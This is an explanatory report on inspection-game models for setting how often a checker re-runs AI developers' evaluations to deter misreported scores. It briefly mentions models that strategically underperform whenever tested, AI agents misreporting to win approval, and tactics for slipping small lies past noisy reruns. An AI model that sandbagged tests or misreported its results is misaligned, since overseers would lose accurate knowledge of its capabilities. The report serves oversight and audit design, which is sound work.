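# How often AI evaluations must be re-run to deter misreporting: inspection games and audit models

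## Re-running developers' AI evaluations, and the models used to study it

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The evaluator gives the model a fixed set of tasks (such as exam questions, programming problems or requests for help with a weapon), records the responses and scores them by a rule. The result is usually a number, such as the share of questions answered correctly. A benchmark is an evaluation that many testers run with the same tasks and scoring rule, which lets people compare models.

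*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how customers choose models by their evaluation scores, investors fund the high scorers, and regulators rely on published results because they cannot observe a model's capabilities directly. The EU's AI Act obliges companies to evaluate the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also tied their release decisions to capability thresholds, so a high enough score on a test of dangerous knowledge commits the company to stronger safeguards.

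A company with that much at stake in a test result has a motive to misreport it. An outside body can deter this by repeating some of the tests and penalising false reports, but repeating every test would be expensive, so it has to decide how many to repeat. Arms-control analysts and tax economists have studied the same question about inspections and audits since the 1960s.

### Who runs the tests, and what a rerun involves

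The company that develops a model has it before anyone else does and can test versions that it never releases. It also has reasons to keep outsiders away. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) says that developers have justifiable concerns about commercial secrets, personal information and systems open to misuse, but that these concerns can also give them an incentive to evade scrutiny. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe the result as companies "checking their own homework". When a developer lets outsiders see non-public material, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the timing and scope of their work and the publication of their findings.

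Outsiders run many tests after a model is released. Of the 248 post-release sources on the social impacts of AI models in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 211 came entirely from third parties. But Brundage and colleagues point out that most third-party work uses only public information and products. People therefore rely most on the developer's own report when a test was run before release or on a version that outsiders can't access.

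In a rerun, a checker such as a regulator or an auditing firm independently repeats an evaluation whose result the developer has already reported, then compares the two results. The checker needs the same version of the model, the same tasks and the details of the set-up: the wording of the prompts, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts it had and the code that scored them. Reruns are much narrower than the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, which would also cover a company's security and internal decision-making.

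Even this narrow job can fail because the necessary materials are missing. Of the 24 benchmarks that *BetterBench* (2024) assessed, 17 came without easy-to-run scripts for replicating their published results, and four had scripts for only some of those results.

### Misreports and honest differences

A misreport is a result that the developer knows to be false. An inflated result makes the model look more capable or safer than it is. For example, a developer might report a programming score of 80% when the test gave 74%, or claim that the model refused 99% of dangerous requests when it refused 93%. A deflated result hides a dangerous capability and the need for safeguards that cost money and delay a release. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) uses the word "sandbagging" for a developer intentionally understating a model's capability, for instance to escape safety regulation. Customers probably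 provide some check on inflated programming scores, since they use the model and may find it disappointing, but hardly anyone outside the company could notice that a model knows more about pathogens than its developer reported.

Some misleading results are not misreports in this sense, and a rerun will not expose them. A model that saw the test questions during training can earn a high score that says little about its ability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from a programming-contest site only if the site had added them before 5 September 2021. A checker who repeats the test with the same questions gets the same inflated score. Other kinds of check can look for this contamination, but Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, warn that a positive finding from their own audit does not show that a named developer trained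 on the benchmark. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) addresses another possibility, that the model itself behaves strategically under test. A model that hides an ability from its developer may well hide it from the checker too, and the developer will have reported the low score honestly.

Two honest runs of the same test can disagree. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run gives different answers. Even with the randomness fixed, computers can round numbers differently (Zhang and Wang, 2024, *Proof of Sampling*). Published scores often don't show how large these differences are. For 14 of the 24 benchmarks in *BetterBench*, the creators neither ran a model more than once nor reported any statistical uncertainty. According to *The Verification Tax* (2026), 65% of the per-subject rankings on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice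 exam, are noise.

So the checker needs a rule for how large a gap counts as suspicious. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulate firms that report figures to a regulator, and their auditor flags a reported share *m*, based on *n* cases, when it differs from the auditor's own figure by more than

ε + 1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*),

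where ε is a margin that the regulator chooses to tolerate. Take ε as zero and a reported share of 50%. With 1,000 cases the rule allows a gap of about 3.1 percentage points, and with 100 cases about 9.8. A developer that adds five points to its score gets caught on the long test and escapes on the short one.

How well such a rule works depends on its detection power, which is the chance that a rerun exposes a false result, and its false-alarm rate, which is the chance that a rerun wrongly flags an honestly reported one. Widening the permitted gap lowers both.

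Engineers can reduce the differences that arise without any misreporting. Zhang and Wang propose giving both computers the same random seed and a form of arithmetic that always rounds the same way. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) repeated 2,100 steps of model training and got results identical to the last bit. Evaluations in which a model browses the web or works with live software would be harder to reproduce.

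### Developer and checker as players in a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, their options, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. Here the developer can report honestly or falsely, and the checker can re-run the evaluation or not. The payoffs below are invented, and they assume that a re-run always exposes a false report and never flags an honest one.

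| | Developer reports honestly | Developer reports falsely |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker re-runs** | checker −1, developer 0 | checker −2, developer −4 |
| **Checker does not re-run** | checker 0, developer 0 | checker −11, developer +1 |

The checker loses 1 when it reruns an evaluation, 1 more if it exposes a misreport, and 11 if a misreport goes undetected. The developer gains 1 from an undetected misreport and loses 4 from one the checker exposes.

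A player's best response is the option that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player is making a best response to the other, so neither gains by changing its choice alone. None of the four cells is an equilibrium, because in each one either the developer or the checker would gain by switching. If the developer is honest, the checker does best to save its money and not re-run the evaluation. But if the checker never re-runs anything, the developer does best to lie. The checker should then re-run, and once it does, the developer should be honest.

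The game has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random. Suppose the checker re-runs one result in five. The developer then gains 1 from a lie four times out of five and loses 4 the other time, which averages to zero, the same as it gets from honesty. Suppose also that the developer lies one time in ten. The checker then loses 1.1 on average whether it re-runs or not. Neither side can do better by changing its behavior, and game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. The developer still lies sometimes, and eliminating that generally requires a checker that can announce a rerun rate and be believed.

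Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applies the same circle of preferences to ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. If the fare is *f* and the fine *b*, checking a fraction *f*/*b* of passengers leaves a passenger indifferent between paying and dodging, and the real figures for Munich were close to this. The model also predicts that fines will just cover the cost of the checks, but in Munich they covered about half. One reason Avenhaus offers is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, so the checks were not really random.

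More basically, arms-control officials complained that the models assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. AI developers might make a similar complaint. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show honest behaviour to be an equilibrium without working out what a state could expect from cheating, so the assumption is not an accusation.

### Where the models came from

In the early 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) credits Dresher (1962) and Kuhn (1963) with introducing inspection games, to monitor arms-control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. In Dresher's version, an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The inspectee can count the inspections as they happen and cheats in at most one period. Von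 Stengel later generalised this game in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014).

The early studies concentrated on a ban on nuclear tests. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) recounts that after 1968 the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons shifted attention to material accountancy, which means checking a state's books on its nuclear material. This shift brought statistics into the models, because even honest measurements disagree, and made the models more similar to the problem of re-running AI evaluations. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a statistical test with the added difficulty that the inspected party can manipulate the data. By 2002 researchers had also applied the approach to financial auditing, insurance and pollution control.

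Economists developed similar models to study crime and tax evasion. In 1968 Gary Becker analysed crime as a choice in which the offender weighs the gain against the likelihood and severity of punishment. In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this idea to taxpayers deciding how much income to declare. The taxpayer in their model takes the chance of an audit as given. An inspection game adds an inspector with their own costs and aims, who may not carry out the audits that would deter best.

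### How far anyone has applied them to AI evaluations

As of December 2026, no published paper appears to compute how often a checker should re-run developers' evaluations to make misreporting unprofitable, though several papers contain parts of the calculation.

The nearest ones concern computing work that a customer has paid for. Zhang and Wang consider a network of independently owned computers that run AI models for a fee, where an operator could save money by secretly using a smaller model. With probability *p*, the system sends the same query to a second computer and compares the answers. Honest work by everyone is the only equilibrium if

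*p* > *C* / ((1 − *r*)(*R* + *S*)),

where *C* is the cost of running the model, *R* the fee, *S* the penalty for cheating and *r* the largest share of the network that one colluding group controls. With a cost of 1, a fee of 1.5, a penalty of 10 and a tenth of the network in collusion, the system must repeat about 9.7% of queries. The formula does not carry over directly to evaluations. Its cheat saves only the cost of some computing, which is small and easy to estimate, while a developer's gain might be a large contract or a release without delay. It also relies on honest answers matching exactly.

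Xia and colleagues study a company that trains a model for a client and might skip steps or falsify its records. The company seals its record of every training step before it learns which steps the auditor will repeat. If the auditor repeats ten of 200 steps, chosen at random, it has a 5% chance of selecting a single bad step and about a 41% chance of selecting at least one if ten are bad. The paper has a separate model of deterrence, but it covers audits of training, not of evaluations. False alarms matter in this work too. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) reports simulations in which confiscating an operator's whole deposit made every strategic form of cheating unprofitable but also ruined the operator whenever an audit flagged it by mistake.

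Other researchers have modelled inspections of AI companies for different offences. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) sets an auditor against a company that may fail to remove people's data from a model, with fines for non-compliance. *Both eyes open* (2023) covers unsafe conduct by AI companies and the incentives of the private regulators meant to catch it. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) contains an inequality very like the one needed for evaluations, weighing the gain from a misreport against the chance of detection and the loss that follows. In that paper, however, the party that misreports is an AI agent seeking approval for an action.

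Work on evaluation and auditing tends to leave out the payoffs. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes random checks backed by financial penalties, aimed mainly at the people who run the benchmarks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates how many audits are needed to find at least one failure. If a quarter of the audited work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance. This calculation treats the failure rate as fixed, but a developer that expects audits may change its behaviour. Burnat and Davidson model firms that adapt to the audit schedule, but they don't specify payoffs or solve for an equilibrium, so their model doesn't give an audit rate that would deter misreporting.

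Dave and colleagues say formal models are scarce here because the mathematics becomes intractable once a model includes many different developers, customers, funders and regulators, all with different information. They use simulation instead. Their objection is fair for a model of the whole market, but the methods Avenhaus applied to treaties and train tickets can handle the far smaller problem of one developer, one checker and one reported number.

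## The rerun rate needed to deter a single false result

In the game above, a rerun always exposed a misreport and never flagged an honest result. Under those conditions, a checker that re-ran one result in five left the developer with nothing to gain by lying. Real reruns miss some misreports and flag some honest results, so a checker has to allow for both errors when it sets its rerun rate, and a model of treaty verification shows how.

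### The deterrence condition

Avenhaus considers a state that has signed an arms-control agreement and an authority that checks whether it complies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state gains from an undetected violation and loses from a detected one. If it complies, its payoff is zero unless the authority raises a false alarm, in which case it loses something, but less than it would from a detected violation.

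The same model fits a developer whose result a checker may re-run. It needs six quantities:

- *G*, the gain, is what the developer gets from a misreport that the checker doesn't catch.
- *L*, the penalty, is everything the developer loses if the checker does catch it, including fines, lost business and lost trust.
- *F*, the false-alarm cost, is what an honest developer loses when the checker wrongly flags its result.
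- *p*, the rerun probability, is the chance that the checker re-runs a given result.
- *w* is the detection power of a rerun.
- *α* is its false-alarm rate.

Start with a developer that misreports. With probability 1 − *p* the checker leaves the result alone and the developer gains *G*. With probability *p* the checker re-runs the evaluation. The rerun then misses the misreport with probability 1 − *w*, and the developer still gains *G*, or exposes it with probability *w*, and the developer loses *L*. On average the developer gets

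(1 − *p*)*G* + *p*(1 − *w*)*G* − *pwL* = *G*(1 − *pw*) − *Lpw*.

Here *pw* is the overall chance of exposure. Exposure turns the developer's gain of *G* into a loss of *L*, a difference of *G* + *L*.

An honest developer loses *F* if the checker re-runs its result and the rerun raises a false alarm. On average it gets −*pαF*. Honesty therefore pays at least as well as misreporting when

−*pαF* ≥ *G*(1 − *pw*) − *Lpw*.

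Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*[*w*(*G* + *L*) − *αF*] ≥ *G*, and so

*p* ≥ *G* / [*w*(*G* + *L*) − *αF*].

This is the deterrence condition. The denominator is the average harm that a rerun does to a liar, minus the average harm that it does to an honest developer. (If that difference is negative, reruns hurt honest developers more than liars, and more of them only make matters worse.)

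The formula can also give a rate above 100%. The checker then can't deter the misreport even by re-running every result. This happens when

*w* < (*G* + *αF*)/(*G* + *L*),

which is the threshold that Avenhaus derives for an authority that always verifies. Below it, the checker needs a better test or a larger penalty.

False alarms complicate the condition only a little. Without them it becomes *p* ≥ 1/[*w*(1 + *L*/*G*)], and the checker needs to know only the ratio of the penalty to the gain. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, find that knowing this ratio is also enough in a wider family of inspection problems. They consider this useful because inspectors can often estimate the payoffs only very roughly.

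*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* applies a similar inequality to AI agents, but assumes that audits make no errors and leaves noisy audits to future work. Its experiments provide little evidence about deterrence. In one condition, an agent gained 2 from an approved violation and lost 1 if an audit exposed it, so misreporting should have been worthwhile unless the chance of detection was at least about two-thirds. The validator audited only 30% of proposals, but only 0.4% of the approved ones broke the rules. In the main experiment, this share stayed below 1% even without audits. The agents, which ran on GPT-4.1, probably weren't maximising their payoffs as the inequality assumes.

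### A worked example

Suppose that a developer would gain 50 from an inflated score, in millions of dollars, and would lose 200 if the checker exposed it. A false alarm would cost an honest developer 20. A rerun exposes 80% of misreports and wrongly flags 5% of honest results. (All of these figures are illustrative.) The checker then needs a rerun rate of at least

50 / [0.8 × (50 + 200) − 0.05 × 20] = 50/199 ≈ 25%.

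At that rate, the developer has about a 20% chance of being exposed if it lies. Its expected loss is about $250,000 whether or not it lies. If it reports honestly, the loss comes from false alarms.

The next table halves and doubles each input, leaving the others as they were.

| Input | Starting value | Rate needed if halved | Rate needed if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain *G* | 50 | 14% | 42% |
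| Penalty *L* | 200 | 42% | 14% |
| Detection power *w* | 0.8 | 51% | 20% (at the maximum, 1.0) |
| False-alarm rate *α* | 0.05 | 25% | 25% |
| False-alarm cost *F* | 20 | 25% | 25% |

False alarms have little direct effect on the rerun rate because *αF* is only 1, while the other term in the denominator is 200. Even if a false alarm were as damaging as a real exposure, the rate would rise only to 26%. But *α* has a much larger indirect effect, because a checker that tolerates fewer false alarms also catches fewer liars.

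Even a 100% rerun rate won't deter a false result if detection power falls below about 20%, the penalty falls below about 14 million, or the gain exceeds 795 million. Each limit assumes the other inputs stay at their starting values.

Halving detection power doubles the required rate, while halving the penalty raises it by only about two-thirds, because a developer that is caught also loses its gain from the false result. The survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for firms that handle personal data, and recommends better inspections over more auditors. In its example, an auditor inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control with probability 0.8, so the chance of catching a given deficiency is 32%. Perfect inspections would raise this only to 40%, whereas inspecting all 20 controls would raise it to 80%.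 The advice therefore depends on costs. It is good advice if automated checks improve inspections at almost no cost, as the survey argues, or if the inspections are poor to begin with.

A single rerun rate may not deter every developer. A rate of 25% deters the developer with 50 million to gain but not one that faces the same penalty and could gain 100 million. Avenhaus and Krieger describe the same problem at the IAEA. Its administrators wanted to use one overall detection probability for states with different incentives, and the statistician Carl Bennett said they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". A checker can set a single rate high enough to deter the developer with the most to gain relative to its penalty, or it can use different rates and justify the differences.

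The checker should also re-run more than 25.1% of results, because at exactly that rate the developer is indifferent between honest and false reporting, and no one will know *G* precisely. If *G* might be 75 million, the checker needs to re-run 34%.

### Inflated and deflated results

If the developer deflates its score instead of inflating it, it gains by avoiding the cost and delay of safeguards. If that gain is worth 150 million and everything else stays the same, the required rerun rate is 150/279, or about 54%.

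Customers may widen the difference, since they are more likely to notice an inflated score than a hidden capability. Suppose that users of a model with an inflated score have a 10% chance of exposing the lie themselves, regardless of what the checker does, and that the penalty is the same. The checker then needs to re-run only 14% of results instead of 25%. So a checker with a fixed budget may have reason to concentrate on tests of dangerous capabilities, even if inflated scores are more common.

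### Where detection power comes from

The detection power, 80% in the example, depends on the size of the lie compared with how much two honest results would differ anyway.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to compare two evaluation results statistically. If a model answers a share *s* of *n* independently chosen questions correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance variation) is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). When the developer and the checker draw separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

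When the reported score and the rerun score are both near 55% and each is based on 500 questions, each has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 3.1 points. Because the checker is looking for inflation, it uses a one-sided test at the 5% level, which flags only reported scores that are too high and has a 5% risk of flagging an honest one. The test allows the reported score to exceed the rerun score by up to 1.645 standard errors of the difference, or 5.2 points.

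Now the developer adds five points to its score. The gap will be five points on average, just below what the rule allows, so the checker catches the lie slightly less than half the time. In general

*w* = Φ(*δ*/*SE* − 1.645),

where *δ* is the size of the lie, *SE* is the standard error of the difference, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below *x* standard deviations above its mean. With 500 questions each, power is about 0.48. With 2,000 questions each, the standard error halves, the permitted gap shrinks to 2.6 points, and power rises to 0.94.

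With the payoffs of the worked example, the checker must re-run about 42% of results if each rerun uses 500 questions, and about 21% if it uses 2,000. The longer test takes more questions overall, about 430 per reported result against 210, but it needs half as many reruns. This saves work that each rerun requires whatever its length, such as getting access to the model and rebuilding the set-up. The checker also wrongly flags fewer honest reports with the longer test, about 1% of them against 2%.

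The checker can use fewer questions by rerunning the developer's own. Scores on separate samples differ partly because one sample contains harder questions, and using the same questions removes this noise. Across 40 pairs of models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that separate samples needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a same-question comparison, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. The reduction should be larger for a rerun, which compares a model with itself, because the same questions are hard for it both times.

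The remaining noise is the variation in the model's answers to a given question. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured this "prediction noise" separately from noise due to the choice of questions, and found that prediction noise was typically larger when models were compared on the same questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces it. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models that each solve about half the questions must differ by 11 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant if the comparison uses separate samples of questions and one answer per question. A difference of 2 to 4 points is enough if it uses the same questions and averaged answers.

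Wang warns that prediction noise alone is usually the wrong measure, because most people want to know a model's general ability, not its performance on 164 particular questions. This concern doesn't apply to a checker, who is verifying the developer's report about those questions.

In an example from Miller, the difficulty of questions is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, so a third of the variance in a score comes from the choice of questions and two-thirds from the model's varying answers. With that split, using the same questions raises the power to detect the five-point lie on 500 questions from about 0.48 to 0.61. If the checker also runs each question ten times, power reaches 0.83, and the required rerun rate falls to 24%. The checker can't raise power much further alone, because the developer's single run still varies by chance. If the developer had also averaged ten runs,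 the checker would almost always catch the lie, and re-running 20% of results would be enough. Requiring developers to report averages over several runs would therefore make their misreports easier to catch.

The report on *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic-centred family of language models, repeated every benchmark three times with the same prompts and settings. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point between runs, and the larger benchmarks had standard deviations of 0.2 points or less. The most variable benchmark, AA-LCR-Ar, had a standard deviation of 3.1 points on average.

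Tests of agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, tend to be noisier. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at programming tasks and found standard deviations above 1.5 points, even with the models' sampling randomness set to zero. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, the standard deviation over three runs ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points across agents. The most variable agent scored 32.7% in one round and 40.2% in another, so a checker that allowed a gap of five points could have accused an honest developer of lying.

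The next table applies these figures to a five-point lie, assuming the developer and checker each do one run and the payoffs are the same as in the worked example.

| Test | Standard deviation between runs | Detection power | Rerun rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger benchmarks in *Jais 3* | 0.2 points or less | almost 1 | 20% |
| Programming agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* | at least 1.5 points | 0.76 at most | 26% or more |
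| AA-LCR-Ar in *Jais 3* | 3.1 points | 0.31 | 66% |
| Most variable agent in *Accelerate Bench* | 3.9 points | 0.23 | 88% |

Standard deviations from three runs are rough, so the last two rows could be well off. But the spread is large enough that a rerun rate that comfortably deters lies about an exam could be useless for a test of agents.

More runs make a false result easier to detect, but they get expensive. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, cite an estimate from the programming-agent study that detecting a two-point difference takes about nine runs and a one-point difference about 36, so halving the size of a misreport quadruples the runs needed to detect it. In their own experiments, agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Scores from identical runs of the same agent and model varied more than the average scores of different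 agent–model pairs.

They also found a check that takes less work, which is to re-run the finished program an agent delivered without asking the agent to write it again. The new score matched the recorded one to within about 0.0002, while scores from identical agent runs typically varied by 0.0107. A checker could likewise re-score the outputs a developer has kept from its evaluation. This would take very little work and would expose a false total, but it wouldn't show that the model in question had produced the outputs.

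No number of questions or runs gives a rerun any power if the model itself underperforms whenever someone tests it.

### How large a lie the developer would choose

A checker that accepts differences of up to five points to allow for honest variation will also accept some lies of three points. It can reduce this tolerance by using more questions and more runs, but not to zero while honest results still vary. The developer knows this and can keep its lie small enough that it may go undetected.

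Suppose each added point brings the developer 10 million, so five points bring 50 million, as in the worked example. Suppose also that the penalty is 200 million whatever the size of the lie. The next table shows the rerun rate needed to deter each size of lie, with separate samples of questions.

| Size of lie | Gain (millions) | Power, 500 questions | Rate needed | Power, 2,000 questions | Rate needed |
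|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 | 0.09 | 54% | 0.16 | 31% |
| 2 points | 20 | 0.16 | 60% | 0.35 | 26% |
| 3 points | 30 | 0.24 | 54% | 0.60 | 22% |
| 5 points | 50 | 0.48 | 42% | 0.94 | 21% |
| 10 points | 100 | 0.94 | 36% | 1.00 | 33% |
| 20 points | 200 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |

With 500 questions, a checker that aimed to deter only a five-point lie would re-run 42% of results. The developer could then add just under three points to its score and expect a profit of about 6 million. To deter every lie of up to five points, the checker has to re-run 60%. With 2,000 questions, it has to re-run 21% to deter only the five-point lie and 31% to deter every lie up to that size.

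Very small lies are unprofitable in this model. A developer that adds a tenth of a point gains 1 million, but still runs the ordinary 5% risk that a rerun flags its result by chance. A flagged developer loses 20 million if it was honest and 200 million if it lied, assuming the investigation that follows finds the original score.

For the largest exaggerations in the table, the required rerun rate rises again because the gain keeps growing while the penalty stays fixed. At a rerun rate of 42%, adding more than about 14 points to the score is profitable even though a rerun would almost certainly expose it. Customers would probably notice a lie that large. A penalty that grew with the size of the lie would also help deter it, up to the limit of what the company can pay.

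The developer may be able to choose both the size of the lie and the size of the test. In a twelve-round simulation by Burnat and Davidson, a firm hides a five-point lie by using 100 cases instead of 1,000. None of the fixed audit schedules they tried caught it, and auditing every round wouldn't have helped. When the auditor also flagged any report based on fewer than 500 cases, it caught the firm at the first audit. They acknowledge that this rule also flags an honest firm that has only a few cases. For AI evaluations, it would exclude HumanEval, which has 164 questions.

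A developer can also inflate a result without making up a number. Another of Burnat and Davidson's simulated firms makes five estimates, each with a standard deviation of four points, and reports the highest, which inflates its figure by about 4.5 points on average. A developer could do the same by running an evaluation several times and presenting the best run as typical. The noisier the test, the more the developer gains, and the harder it is to detect the inflation by rerunning the test.

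The weakest part of the table is the assumption that each point is worth the same. If a developer is one point behind a rival, a lie of just over a point may be worth nearly as much as a lie of ten. The same is true of deflated results near a capability threshold. Suppose that a score of 50% on a test of dangerous knowledge would oblige the developer to add safeguards, and that the model scores 52%. The developer needs to hide only slightly more than two points to gain the whole 150 million. Power against a lie of that size is 0.16 with 500 questions and 0.35 with 2,000. Deterrence requires at least 0.43, so even re-running every result wouldn't be enough unless the samples had about 2,700 questions. If both sides used the same 500 questions and averaged ten runs, re-running about 55% of results would be enough. Results close to a threshold therefore need the most careful reruns, especially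 when the reported score is just on the safe side.

*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) includes this kind of choice in its theory. The inspector announces its test in advance, the inspectee picks the violation that is hardest to detect, and the inspector designs the test to do as well as possible against that choice. In the main example, the inspectee wants to divert a fixed amount of material and decides only how to spread it over time. A developer can also settle for a smaller lie, but the same principle applies, so the *w* in the deterrence condition should be the power against the lie that suits the developer best.

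### Choosing the false-alarm rate

The calculations so far have mostly used a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is only a convention. The checker can choose another rate by changing the gap it permits.

Avenhaus first considers an authority that has a fixed false-alarm rate and can choose whether to verify. As in the game above, honest behaviour is not an equilibrium, because the authority gains nothing by verifying a state that complies and risks a false alarm, which harms the authority as well as the state.

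He then changes the rules so that the authority always verifies, chooses the false-alarm rate, and credibly announces that rate to the state. The authority's detection power rises from zero, when it never raises a false alarm, to one, when it flags everyone. At some rate in between, α₀, the state is indifferent between complying and cheating. It cheats at lower rates and complies at higher ones.

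The authority does best by choosing α₀. A higher rate would cause more false alarms without deterring any more cheating. At a lower rate the state would cheat, which is worse for the authority than any false alarm. Avenhaus shows that the authority's choice of α₀ and the state's compliance form an equilibrium, and he calls this surprising, since at α₀ the state would do equally well by cheating. The state must comply in equilibrium because, if it cheated at α₀, the authority would raise the rate slightly, and complying would become strictly better.

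The same reasoning applies to a checker that re-runs only some results. For each rerun rate, the deterrence condition holds with equality at a particular false-alarm rate. The next table gives this false-alarm rate, assuming a five-point lie, the worked example's payoffs and separate samples of questions.

| Questions on each side | Rerun rate | False-alarm rate needed | Honest reports wrongly flagged |
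|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 500 | 50% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| 500 | 42% | 5% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 25% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 2,000 | 25% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

With the short test, a checker that re-runs only a quarter of results has to use a standard so strict that it flags a quarter of the honest results it re-runs. Developers would probably not tolerate that for long. With 2,000 questions and the same rerun rate, the checker flags 1% of the honest results it re-runs.

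The harm from a false alarm depends on what the checker does next. If it privately repeats the test and clears the developer, *F* consists of some staff time and perhaps a delay. If it publishes its suspicion before repeating the test, an honest developer may lose almost as much as one that lied. The required rerun rate would barely change, as the worked example showed, but honest developers would lose much more.

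Inspectors don't seem to choose their false-alarm rates in this way. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, they use a conventional value such as 1% or 5%, and nobody has yet applied the strategic method in practice, because it depends so heavily on knowing both sides' payoffs. In Avenhaus and Krieger's model of a single inspection at some point during a year, the inspectee gains more the longer a violation goes undetected and may start one after the inspector has left. For some payoffs in this model, no false-alarm rate deters the violation. Re-running only a fraction of results can also make deterrence impossible at any false-alarm rate. At a rerun rate of 10%, the developer in the worked example would still gain by lying even if the checker flagged every result that it re-ran.

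## How many results in one report to re-run

The deterrence condition treats each result separately, but developers usually publish many results at once. A report might give scores on 40 evaluations, only a few of which the developer has falsified. The developer has to decide how many to falsify, and the checker has to decide how many to re-run. Inspectors in other fields have the same problem. Avenhaus and Canty point out that limits on time and resources generally mean inspectors can check only a random sample of the reported data.

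### The chance of catching at least one false result

Suppose a report contains *N* results, *r* of them false, and the checker re-runs *n* results chosen at random. Assume for now that a rerun always exposes a false result. The developer then escapes detection only if the sample contains none of the *r* false results.

Take the false results one at a time. The first escapes if it is among the *N* − *n* results that the checker leaves alone, which has probability (*N* − *n*)/*N*. If it does escape, the second false result is one of the *N* − 1 others, and the checker leaves *N* − *n* − 1 of those alone. Continuing in this way, the chance that all of them escape is

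(*N* − *n*)/*N* × (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *n* − *r* + 1)/(*N* − *r* + 1).

If four of 40 results are false and the checker reruns 17, the chance that the checker misses all four is 23/40 × 22/39 × 21/38 × 20/37, or about 9.7%. The checker therefore has about a 90.3% chance of catching the developer. With 16 reruns the chance is 88.4%, so a checker that wants at least a 90% chance needs 17.

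If each rerun instead has detection power *w*, a sample that happens to contain *j* false results misses them all with probability (1 − *w*)^*j*. The exact answer averages this over the possible values of *j*, but there is a good shortcut. Any given false result has a chance of *wn*/*N* of being both re-run and exposed, so the chance that all *r* escape is roughly

(1 − *wn*/*N*)^*r*.

If *w* is 0.8, the 17 reruns catch the developer 82% of the time, and the checker needs 22 to reach 90%. If *w* is 0.48, as it was for a five-point lie on a 500-question test, 17 reruns catch the developer 60% of the time, and the checker needs to rerun 37 of the 40 results to reach 90%. These figures assume that each rerun succeeds or fails independently of the others. If one trick defeats every rerun, such as giving the checker a different model from the one in the report, more reruns won't help.

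Re-running more results also makes a false alarm more likely. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per rerun, a checker that re-runs 17 honest results has a 58% chance of flagging at least one. Even at 1%, the typical rate in the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms, it would flag 16% of honest reports. To flag only 5% of them, it would need a rate of about 0.3% per rerun, which would cut the power to detect a five-point lie on a 2,000-question test from 0.94 at the 5% rate to 0.67. It may be better to keep the looser standard and privately repeat any test that raises a flag.

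All of this depends on the developer not knowing which results the checker will choose. If the checker always re-ran every fifth result, a developer who knew where the count started could misreport the others without being caught. The developer must also finalize its whole report before it learns the selection. At plants that make nuclear fuel, for example, operators file their operating data in a "mailbox" in near real time, and IAEA inspectors then arrive on random dates at short notice, so operators can't revise their figures to suit the visit.

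### The sampling formula in nuclear safeguards

In the exact calculation, each fraction after the first is slightly smaller than (*N* − *n*)/*N*. The chance of missing everything is therefore at most (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*. Setting this equal to *β*, the chance of a complete miss that the inspector is willing to accept, and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*r*)), rounded up.

This is the IAEA's basic formula for deciding how many items to verify. For 40 results, four false ones and a *β* of 10%, it gives 17.5, which rounds up to 18, one more than the exact count. The formula never gives too small a sample. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that an exact method needs at most three fewer samples than the formula in all cases relevant to safeguards.

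Aslam, Popa and Rivest's *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit* gives a formula that election officials can use with a pocket calculator. It replaces *N* with *N* − (*r* − 1)/2, which gives the correct 17 here, and proves that the result is never too small.

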